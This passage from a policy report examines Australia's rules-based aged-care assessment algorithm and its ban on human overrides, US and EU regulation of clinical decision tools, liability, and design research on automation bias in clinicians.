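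The health department describes the IAT's algorithm as "guided by a set of rules" in internal papers. These became public under freedom-of-information law, along with Blackwood's *Dot points on override* (2025), an email by the official in charge of the assessment system. ANAO, the national audit office, also calls the algorithm rules-based in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

An assessment starts with an interview, which can take up to three hours for a person with complex needs. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry about 24% of assessments take place by telephone. The assessor enters answers on topics such as mobility, memory and daily living, and adds any of 11 standard questionnaires that apply. The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care* explains that the software scores the answers and applies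 rules to sort the person into one of eight funding levels.

According to the released papers, the algorithm has three layers. The first scores what the person can do, and the second scores how well their needs are already met. A woman whose daughter helps her wash may therefore get less than a woman with the same difficulties who has no help. The third layer adds "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complex than another's with similar scores. It uses regression equations, which weight each factor based on past data.

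The department built the algorithm using data from about 22,000 assessments, so the IAT, like QCancer, is a rule-based tool whose formula is partly based on data.

The annual funding runs from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can raise or lower a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The algorithm can also place people in a separate entry-level programme or classify them as ineligible for ongoing support. A second algorithm sets people's priority for Support at Home.

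### What assessors and delegates can change

The formal decision falls to an assessment delegate, an official who reviews the file and approves the services. The delegate should normally be someone other than the assessor.

| Part of the assessment | What staff can do |
|---|---|
| Answers entered in the tool | The assessor chooses them, and the delegate can send them back for review once |
| Ongoing funding level | Neither can raise or lower it |
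| Priority for Support at Home | Neither can change it |
| Short-term care, such as end-of-life care or help to regain abilities | They can recommend it in place of the tool's result |
| Residential care | They can recommend it if they are not also recommending ongoing home support |
| Support plan | The assessor writes it, within the funding level |

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 6* (2026) also lists an override for people who transferred from the earlier scheme and are being reassessed. There is no exception for First Nations people. In answers prepared for assessors, the department suggested using culturally appropriate questionnaires within the tool instead.

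The ban on changing a funding level seems to be enforced more through law and supervision than through software. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* tells assessors not to move a person to a higher or lower level and tells delegates not to approve such a change. These instructions would be unnecessary if the software made the change impossible. According to the department's papers, the software prompts assessors for a reason when they override a result, and officials will monitor overrides and raise any that break the guidance with the assessors' employers. An Australian assessor could probably enter a different level but has no legal power to do so, whereas in Philadelphia the obstacle was on the ordering screen.

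### How assessors lost the power to override

In 2021 a royal commission on aged care recommended replacing the existing assessment programmes with a single process. Work on the IAT had begun in 2020. In a small trial in 2022, assessors used it to interview actors playing older people and could override its results.

A national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data for the department, advised running such a system for a period without letting it determine funding directly. The firm did not examine the model or whether it would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. It also found that fewer than 3% of participants had completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them, and that assessors had made little use of the memory tests in the first half of the trial.

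The department told the Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove overrides during the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget. Assessors learned of the decision much later. Some time between May and 1 November 2025, the department explicitly forbade them to change the tool's decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The new assessment manual came out on 31 October, the day before the rule took effect. Officials described the change as a clarification, but they had prepared an answer to the objection that "we are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

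By late March 2026, about 800 people had asked for an internal review. At the time of the Senate hearing, the department had finalised 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 (13%). Aged Care Guide reports different figures: 92 decisions affirmed, 132 varied or set aside, 215 requests withdrawn and 102 without legal standing. Excluding the withdrawn and invalid requests, reviewers changed 59% of 224 decisions. The 13% may be so much lower because it includes those requests.

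Neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate. People who pursued a review probably had stronger cases than most, and others may not have known they had grounds for one. Reviewers may also have changed some results because the assessor had entered something incorrectly, rather than because the formula was wrong.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry in April 2026. The opposition's Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore assessors' power to vary the result. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool had been used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment. The Senate committee's interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at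 Home Algorithms*.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find an adequate explanation of how the system turned answers into results.

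Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" that it had created.

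The department had also not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. This matters more when nobody can correct the result, because professional skill can then affect it only through the assessor's answers.

Anderson said the IAT was a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair, because the formula is simple enough for an expert to check yet the regulations set out only its first two layers and leave out the regression equations. A fixed formula is as hard to challenge as a learned model if nobody outside the department can see it. The department published information about the classification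 algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce results.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The charity MND Australia, which represents people with motor neurone disease, had warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry focused on complaints could fail to examine the algorithm itself. The report is therefore strong evidence that the department ran and explained the system badly, but it cannot show whether assessors would have chosen better funding levels.

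The department replied that it had tested the IAT's questions in the 22,000 trial assessments and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to improve the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide similarly reports that the algorithm itself had no trial before its introduction. The Philadelphia block had a comparison group, and researchers watched for harm and stopped the block after four delayed treatments. Australia banned overrides nationwide on a single day, so nobody can make the same comparison.

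The main one of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" it and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priority, and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027. The independent review could answer the question the Ombudsman left open if experts assessed a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, and the reviewers later checked whether the funded care met those people's needs.

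### The case for forbidding overrides

The department's main argument is consistency. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the Senate inquiry that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest level at the time, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Regional differences in health are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

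A related argument for fixed rules is that they treat families equally. If assessors can raise a result, families who know how to argue may get more funding than families who accept the first answer. A fixed rule gives both the same amount for the same recorded needs.

Cost also matters, because the budget is limited and an assessor sees the person in need but not the others on the waiting list. Most overrides would probably go upwards. If assessors raised 10,000 people by one level, it would cost between A$53 million and A$200 million more a year. Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds under the old scheme as evidence that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence than the regional differences, because people can leave money unspent when no provider is available. The government has blamed a lack of provider capacity for its own underspending on the new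 programme.

Letting assessors override an algorithm improves decisions only if they are right more often than the algorithm in the cases they override. Suppose they override 100 results. If the algorithm was right in 40 of those cases and the assessors are right in 60, 20 more people get the correct level. But if assessors act mostly from sympathy or under pressure from families, the algorithm might have been right in 70 and the assessors in 25, and 45 more people would get the wrong level.

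These invented figures show why the algorithm's average accuracy does not settle the dispute. An algorithm that is right for 90% of people can still be wrong for most of those whose results an assessor would change. The only way to know whether this is happening is to study the overrides. If the department kept records of overrides from before the ban, they would show which cases assessors thought the tool got wrong, though someone would still have to check whether the assessors were right.

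### The case against

The emergency doctors who overrode the HEART score for a small minority of patients caught a third of the events, which suggests that clinicians can identify some cases that a rule does not fit. Judging care needs is different work from assessing chest pain, so this finding is a reason to test assessors' overrides but does not prove that they would be good.

Assessors can also record what they learn as notes in the IAT's free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use these notes to set the funding level. Julia Atkinson, another senior official, told the Senate inquiry that the notes help the assessor write the support plan. Senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care.

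A score of what a person can do today is a poor guide to what they will need in ten months if their illness is advancing, but an assessor who knows the diagnosis can foresee the decline. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint to the Ombudsman from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological illness, who had substantial needs and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. One complaint does not show how common such cases are.

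A second objection concerns how the department built the rules. The Hindustan Times article argues that the best method would have been to record what care people needed, then check whether the care they received led to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that the department did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support people with particular answers would need. The article adds that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate and that the errors compound. This is partly right. If everyone answered all 11, and each was correct for 95% of people independently of the others, 57% of people would have no errors. But most people do not answer all 11, and small errors in opposite directions can cancel out when software adds up scores.

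The consistency argument also has a limit, because a rule applied consistently repeats its mistakes, as the kidney formula did with its race term. When assessors can override a formula, one of them may notice that it has misjudged someone. A mandatory formula gives everyone in the same position the same wrong result, and its owners can no longer learn from refusals, which Morris's group used to find faults in its ventilator and insulin protocols.

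The ban also leaves it unclear who is responsible. Atkinson told the inquiry that the delegate provides "a point of check and balance within the assessment" by confirming that the assessor completed the tool properly. The delegate still formally decides the funding level but has no power to choose a different one. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners call human oversight, transparency and review essential. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the IAT, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

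The objections are strongest against a total ban on overrides. Anderson's proposal would keep the algorithm's result as the starting point and let a delegate depart from it only on stated grounds. This would preserve most of the consistency if delegates rarely did so. The department fears they would do so often, and the variation under the old system gives it some reason for concern.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

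An assessor who thinks a result is too low cannot change it, but still chooses the answers entered into the tool. Many of these answers require judgement. For example, a man who can wash himself, but slowly and with a risk of falling, might reasonably be recorded as independent or as needing help. GPs using QCancer got widely differing risk estimates for the same case without trying to influence the figure. An assessor who had learned which answers raise the funding level could choose them deliberately.

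The official procedure leaves some room for changing answers to get a different care level. Delegates may return an assessment because "the care level is not appropriate or sufficient", and they can ask the assessor to review the answers in the tool as well as the support plan. The assessor then amends the answers, finalises the assessment again and resubmits it. This is proper when the first answers were wrong, and it is the only correction available before the decision. But if the answers were accurate and the care level still seemed too low, the assessor can raise it only by making the answers less accurate. Each assessment can be reviewed this way only once, which makes it harder to keep adjusting answers until the desired level appears.

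There is no direct evidence of how often Australian assessors do this, and officials could not tell the Senate inquiry how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. Evidence from Colombia's welfare system shows that the risk is real. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examined a poverty score used to decide who qualified for social programmes. After local officials received the formula, an unusually large number of households began to score just on the eligible side of the cut-off.

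The Colombian result suggests a conflict between two of the Ombudsman's aims. Publishing the IAT's formula lets older people and outside experts check a decision, but it also shows assessors which answers most affect the level. If assessors could openly override the tool, they would have less reason to adjust their answers, because they could record a true answer and still argue for a different level.

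Altered answers do more damage than open overrides, because an override leaves a reason that somebody can check, while an altered answer looks like any other. The department plans to refine the algorithm by monitoring its outcomes, but if assessors gave false answers to get around a rule, the rule would appear to suit everybody. The department could look for signs of altered answers by comparing answers before and after a delegate returns an assessment, and by checking whether scores cluster just above the cut-offs between funding levels.

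## Which laws cover tools that are not AI

Australian law requires officials who apply a fixed formula to accept its result. American and European laws on clinical tools mostly set conditions for selling a tool or using it on patients. Some of these laws depend on whether the tool is AI, while others apply equally to a printed flowchart.

One example is a heart-risk calculator in a hospital's record system. It puts a patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history into a published formula and shows the doctor the patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. The formula never changes in use, but statisticians derived its weights from the records of past patients.

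### The American test for device software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support. Under the U.S. Code, software for clinicians falls outside device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or a sensor.
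2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's details or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

These conditions apply whether or not the software is AI. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that makers explain in plain language how their software reaches its recommendations, whether through an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning. The guidance sets out how the agency interprets the law, but it is not binding.

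The hospital's calculator gives the doctor one percentage. The FDA thinks the exemption covers lists of options, ranked or unranked, and that software giving one specific output is a device. However, it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples of such software closely resembles the hospital's calculator. It predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

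This tolerance is recent. *Clinical Decision Support Tool FDA Requirements* (Eto, 2022), a flowchart for researchers, placed risk scores and probabilities of disease outside the exemption, along with urgent warnings about sepsis and stroke. The FDA has since changed its approach to some risk scores without any change in the statute, so it could reverse that change without a new law.

The table applies the guidance to several kinds of tool.

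| Tool | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term heart-risk score | Does not intend to enforce device rules | One appropriate output, with time to review it |
| Warning about a drug interaction or allergy | Exempt if clinicians can review its basis | Matches patient details to accepted references |
| Set of guideline-based orders to choose from | Exempt on the same condition | Leaves the choice to the clinician |
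| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Specific output for an urgent decision |
| Software that reads an ECG | Device | Analyses a signal |
| Software that uses ECG reports and heart enzymes to find possible heart attacks | Device | Specific output for an urgent decision |

Simple tools can therefore face stricter regulation than complicated ones. The sepsis alert in the Saudi trial used three signs that a nurse could check by hand, but the same alert in an American hospital would count as a medical device. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs by analysing a database of clinical studies can be exempt if it identifies the studies and explains the ranking. An automated HEART score would probably be a device too, because it uses an ECG finding and a troponin result to sort patients with chest pain, although a doctor can add up the same score on paper without using software.

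A fixed rule can also fail the review condition if its maker does not explain it. The FDA's example is software that ranks depression treatments but does not provide the full clinical studies behind the ranking or show which of those studies best match the patient. The agency treats it as a device even though the decision is not urgent. A simple points score with secret weights would probably fail for the same reason.

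The review condition is weak because it requires only that clinicians be able to check a tool's advice, and patients depend on them actually doing so. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, and reasons that it increases when a decision is urgent because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. But people often fail to check even without an emergency, as the students in the prescribing experiment and the clinicians in the head-scan simulation did.

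The Secretary of Health and Human Services can issue an order bringing a type of exempt software back under regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment, and consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the software's advice.

### Discrimination rules that reach paper flowcharts

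Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health care based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It applies to programmes that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds or runs and to the federal insurance marketplace, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. Section 1557 therefore covers nearly every American hospital.

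In 2024 HHS added 45 CFR 92.210, a rule that covers "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that supports clinical decisions. Privacy + Security Academy's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools Including AI* (2024) reports that the proposed rule had described tools ranging from flowcharts and clinical guidelines to complex algorithms. A head-injury rule on a laminated card is therefore covered, although the FDA's software guidance could not apply to it because it is not software.

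The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires hospitals and clinics to make reasonable efforts, on an ongoing basis, to identify tools they use whose inputs measure any of the protected characteristics. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. These duties took effect in May 2025, 300 days after the rule did, and do not apply to the companies that make the tools.

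The heart-risk calculator uses age and sex, so the hospital has to identify it. The hospital does not have to remove them from the formula, which would make its predictions worse. A reasonable effort might be to check whether the calculator is as accurate for the hospital's female patients as for its male ones. The rule is best suited to finding tools like the old kidney equation, which included a race term. If a formula does not use race but is less accurate for Black patients, the hospital would not have to identify it on that ground, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

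That general ban may now be harder to use. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes an October 2026 rule under which HHS no longer uses disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than another. The change probably matters little for a formula with an explicit race multiplier, which is not neutral, but it could matter a great deal for a formula that leaves race out and still gives worse results for one group.

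### Certification of health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but health care providers need certified systems to earn higher Medicare payments and avoid reductions. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024.

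Unlike the FDA, ONC distinguishes rules written by people from relationships learned from data. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) describes "evidence-based" tools as rules-based and gives the example of a rule recommending a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks. *Decision support interventions* defines a predictive tool as one whose algorithms or models "derive relationships from training data" to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. The heart-risk calculator is a fixed formula, but it probably counts as predictive because its weights came from patients' data. ONC leaves the classification to the developer.

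The classification affects how much information a record system must be able to display about a tool. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists 13 fields for a rule-based tool and 31 for a predictive one. The 13 include who developed the rule, who funded it and whether it uses a patient's race, sex or date of birth. Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

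ONC is now withdrawing these requirements. Its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all the information fields for both kinds of tool and the risk-management requirement for predictive tools. The old requirements formally apply until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. Developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. That is plausible, since explaining QCancer to GPs made no detectable difference to how far they moved towards its figures.

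Clinicians at the bedside may lose little without the fields, but the fields could also help the hospital staff who choose tools. A hospital trying to find every tool that uses race, as section 1557 requires, could have looked in the record system. Without the fields, it may have to ask each supplier or put the requirement in its contracts. Some commenters warned ONC that the proposal would shift such work from developers to health care providers.

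HTI-5 keeps the requirement that record systems let clinicians give feedback on rule-based tools. This may be the more valuable requirement, because clinicians' objections can expose faults in a rule.

### Europe's definition of an AI system

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies only to AI systems. Article 3 defines these as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A program that applies the Canadian CT Head Rule exactly as published should therefore fall outside the Act.

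The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 make the boundary less clear. They count some systems built on human knowledge as AI if the software reasons from that knowledge, and they give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. Those systems used rules and facts from medical specialists to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. A computerised insulin protocol also contains specialists' if-then rules. Its developers could argue that it only carries out those rules, while a regulator could reply that it reaches a conclusion about each patient, as an expert system does.

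The heart-risk calculator is also a borderline case. Its weights came from data, so its rules did not come solely from people. However, the guidelines exclude some established uses of linear and logistic regression from the definition of AI because they do not go beyond basic data processing. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that this exclusion covers a published regression formula, but a neural network using the same five inputs would clearly be AI.

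The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment, whether or not the software is AI. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, and it is in class III, the strictest, if a wrong decision could cause death. An independent body must assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold. The hospital's calculator would therefore probably need this assessment in Europe, although the FDA would not enforce its device rules against it in the United States.

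The AI Act classes a calculator as high-risk if it is AI and needs an independent assessment as a medical device. Article 14 then requires the provider to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, known in the article as automation bias. This duty applies only to high-risk AI systems, so the maker of a fixed-rule alert has no equivalent duty under the Act, even if clinicians follow the alert just as readily. The medical-device rules require makers of any device to reduce the risk of user error, but they do not mention automation bias.

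These duties are not yet in force. The Act, as adopted, applies them to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a later date.

### Liability for following or refusing a tool

A tool's regulatory status does not determine whether a clinician was negligent in following or overriding it. In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and caused harm. American courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish that standard. Either side may use a guideline or risk score as evidence, but whether the doctor followed it does not automatically decide the question of negligence. In England, a doctor who departs from a NICE guideline can argue that a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, as long as their view withstands logical scrutiny.

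Suppose a doctor sends a patient home because of a HEART score below 4, and the patient then has a heart attack. The doctor can cite the score as accepted practice. But if the patient had the highest troponin rating, the patient's lawyer can argue that a careful doctor would not have relied on the total. The American study of HEART overrides would support this argument, since doctors in the study admitted nearly all such patients.

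Refusing correct advice may look worse in court than following bad advice, because the record shows the warning and who dismissed it. A typed reason can help the doctor by showing that they considered the advice before refusing it. Tools that require a reason have larger effects, perhaps partly because doctors fear lawsuits, although the extra effort of typing could also explain this.

There is little direct evidence that liability makes clinicians follow tools. Information about lawsuits hardly changed orders in the head-scan simulation, and consequences for the GP or practice had no detectable effect on referrals in the 2025 cancer experiment. Both studies tested legal or professional risk in general, not the legal consequences of refusing a tool. Maine tried a more direct approach in the 1990s by letting participating doctors use compliance with certain guidelines as a legal defence. Few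 ever relied on it, so it is hard to tell from the scheme how strong such protection would have to be to change practice.

A patient might also sue the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product whether or not it is AI. If an error in the heart-risk formula injured a patient, the manufacturer could be liable without proof that it had been careless. The patient would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, which is difficult when a doctor made the final decision.

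### Whether the line should fall at AI

The best reasons for separate AI rules concern how the tools are built. Experts can read a fixed formula and work out its answer for any patient, whereas a learned model may have picked up misleading patterns that nobody notices until it is used at a different hospital. Requirements for training data, testing across patient groups and monitoring after updates make sense for learned models but would add little for a rule with three criteria. Limiting the requirements to AI also spares hospitals from documenting every printed protocol and simple calculator.

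The evidence on how these tools influence clinicians does not justify treating AI differently. Fixed rules also mislead their users, and no study has shown that clinicians check them more carefully than they check learned models. A legal duty to counter automation bias that applies only to AI therefore leaves out many tools known to cause it.

Legally separating AI from other tools also gives manufacturers a reason to avoid AI. A manufacturer could replace a learned model with a fixed formula that gives nearly the same recommendations. It would then escape the European duty on automation bias, though clinicians would be no more likely to catch an error. Patients might still benefit if outsiders could inspect the formula, but the manufacturer could keep it secret.

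The FDA's conditions fit the evidence better because they depend on the form of the advice and the time available to check it. But the prescribing experiment found many errors with alerts of a kind that the FDA generally exempts. A better approach would keep the AI-specific rules for how learned models are built and apply the duties on over-reliance to any software whose wrong advice could seriously harm a patient. The EU's device classes already grade software by potential harm, so they could set the threshold. Those duties would then cover an insulin protocol whether its doses came from specialists' rules or a neural network, but not a calculator for low-risk decisions.

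## Design choices that keep clinicians' judgement active

The designers of a rule-based tool have to decide which patients it covers, when its advice appears, what form the advice takes and what happens when a clinician rejects it. There is evidence on each of these choices, but much of it comes from studies of AI tools.

### Saying when the rule does not apply

Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, deal with antibiotics that doctors must choose before the laboratory has identified the infection. Their framework allows the software only two outputs: a class of antibiotic, or an explicit statement that it makes no recommendation, which they call abstention. One set of rules picks possible antibiotics, and a separate set decides whether the software may recommend any of them. It abstains for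 one of five recorded reasons:

- Required information is missing.
- The patient has a risk that the rules cannot assess.
- The patient's data trigger rules that contradict each other.
- The patient belongs to a group that the designers excluded.
- Doubt remains even though none of the other reasons applies.

Gárate and colleagues did not test the framework on clinicians or patients. The case for it comes from errors with other tools. For example, Intermountain's clinicians had to remember to stop the insulin protocol for patients on large liquid feeds. The software could have excluded these patients automatically if the record showed how they were fed.

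Average accuracy is a poor guide to which patients a rule should cover. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used the records of 6,928 patients to compare an AI model's treatment advice with what the patients' doctors had done. They estimated that following the model would have led to better results overall. The advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal findings in many body systems, but not in patients who were simply more severely ill. A designer of a fixed rule can make a similar comparison using old records and exclude the groups in which the rule does worse than doctors.

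When a tool abstains, it should display a message saying so. A doctor could take a blank screen to mean that the software had checked the dose and found it safe, as the students in the prescribing experiment probably did when an alert was missing. A line beside the order, such as "Dose not checked: patient on dialysis", would prevent this without interrupting anyone, provided the doctor reads it.

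### Before, alongside or after the clinician's own judgement

Tools have much less effect when clinicians have to open them themselves. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) collected 66 trials that compared two versions of computerised advice. Providing the advice automatically rather than on request raised adherence to recommended care by at least 20 percentage points. Designers of automatic tools have to choose when the advice appears.

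An early alert can narrow a doctor's thinking. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Patel, a hospital doctor in Illinois, describes opening a record, seeing a sepsis banner and wondering why the alert had fired instead of what was wrong with the patient. Brodkin, another hospital doctor, replies in the same article that unaided doctors also settle on an idea too soon, and that an alert can make them reconsider.

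An experiment without AI supports giving advice early when it widens the range of diagnoses clinicians consider. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 GPs diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking questions about them. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking anything. A second group gave a diagnosis, then saw the possible diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out, and could change their answer. A third group had no list.

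GPs who saw the list early were right in 69% of cases, compared with 63% for GPs without a list. GPs who saw it late were right in 65%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over having no list. The early list did not lead GPs to ask more questions or take longer. Kostopoulou and colleagues compared each list with no list but did not report a direct test of early against late, so the advantage of showing the list early rather than late is less certain than it appears from these percentages.

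The likely explanation is that a GP's first ideas determine which questions they ask. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* describes earlier work in which GPs who did not mention cancer after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it at the end.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested when to show AI advice, in a trial with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4, a large language model. The doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The others answered first, pasted their answers into the AI and could then revise them. The AI also summarised where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

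Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about 10 points. No group answered the cases twice without AI, so some of the second group's improvement may have come from having a second look.

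Seeing the AI first produced scores 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. But the AI's advice also differed between the two groups. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given the doctor's answers, and 3% when it had not. Advice that repeats the doctor's own diagnoses adds little as a second opinion. A doctor's opinion cannot change a fixed rule's output unless it influences what gets entered, so putting the advice first may matter less for a fixed rule.

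In the 146 cases where doctors answered before seeing the AI's advice, the advice raised their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

### A second clinician instead of a second look

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining clinicians with a tool, using four online studies of knee scans, ECGs, spine X-rays and videos from inside the bowel. In one arrangement, the clinician saw the tool's answer together with the case. In another, the clinician answered first, saw the tool's answer and then decided. In the third, the clinician never saw the tool's answer, and software asked a second clinician whenever the first one disagreed with the tool. Cabitza and colleagues simulated the third arrangement from answers that clinicians had already given.

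| Share of cases right | Knee scans | ECGs | Spine X-rays | Bowel videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Tool alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Tool's answer shown with the case | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Clinician answers first, then sees the tool's | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

No arrangement was best in every case. For knee scans and ECGs, results were worse when clinicians had to answer before seeing the tool's answer than when they saw it straight away, although answering first is commonly recommended to reduce automation bias. Clinicians who have already committed to a wrong answer may keep it even when the tool is right. The knee-scan comparison used different scans for the two arrangements, so some of the gap may be due to one set being harder.

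The second-clinician result follows from arithmetic. If a clinician reads knee scans correctly 76% of the time, the tool is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both are right in 0.76 × 0.80, or 60.8% of cases. They disagree in 34.4%, and a second clinician settles 76% of those correctly, which adds 26.1%. The total is 86.9%, almost exactly the simulation's result. In the remaining 4.8% of cases, both are wrong and nobody reviews the decision because they agree.

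This calculation requires a yes-or-no question and a second clinician who does not make the same mistakes as the first. Someone must also do the extra work, since clinicians and the tool disagreed on 32% of the knee scans. For ECGs, where clinicians were right only 54% of the time, asking another clinician helped much less than showing clinicians the tool's answer.

The arithmetic would be the same for a fixed rule that was right 80% of the time. The tools for knee scans and ECGs were simulated, so their answers involved no machine learning. Real fixed rules could give different results if clinicians and rules tend to make mistakes on the same patients.

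The best time to show a tool's advice depends on the task. Early advice works well when the tool is reminding clinicians of possibilities, such as diagnoses that could explain chest pain. Asking for the clinician's answer first is worth the extra work when wrong advice could do serious harm that is hard to undo, as with removing a breathing tube. For arithmetic, such as calculating an insulin dose, there is little reason to make nurses work out the answer first, since having the tool do it prevents mistakes.

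### One recommendation or several options

After comparing the model with past decisions, Sivaraman and colleagues ran an experiment on how to present its advice. They gave 228 American critical-care physicians complex sepsis cases, the kind in which the model did less well. For each case, the physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experienced specialists had rated every choice beforehand, and the researchers counted those with the top rating as optimal.

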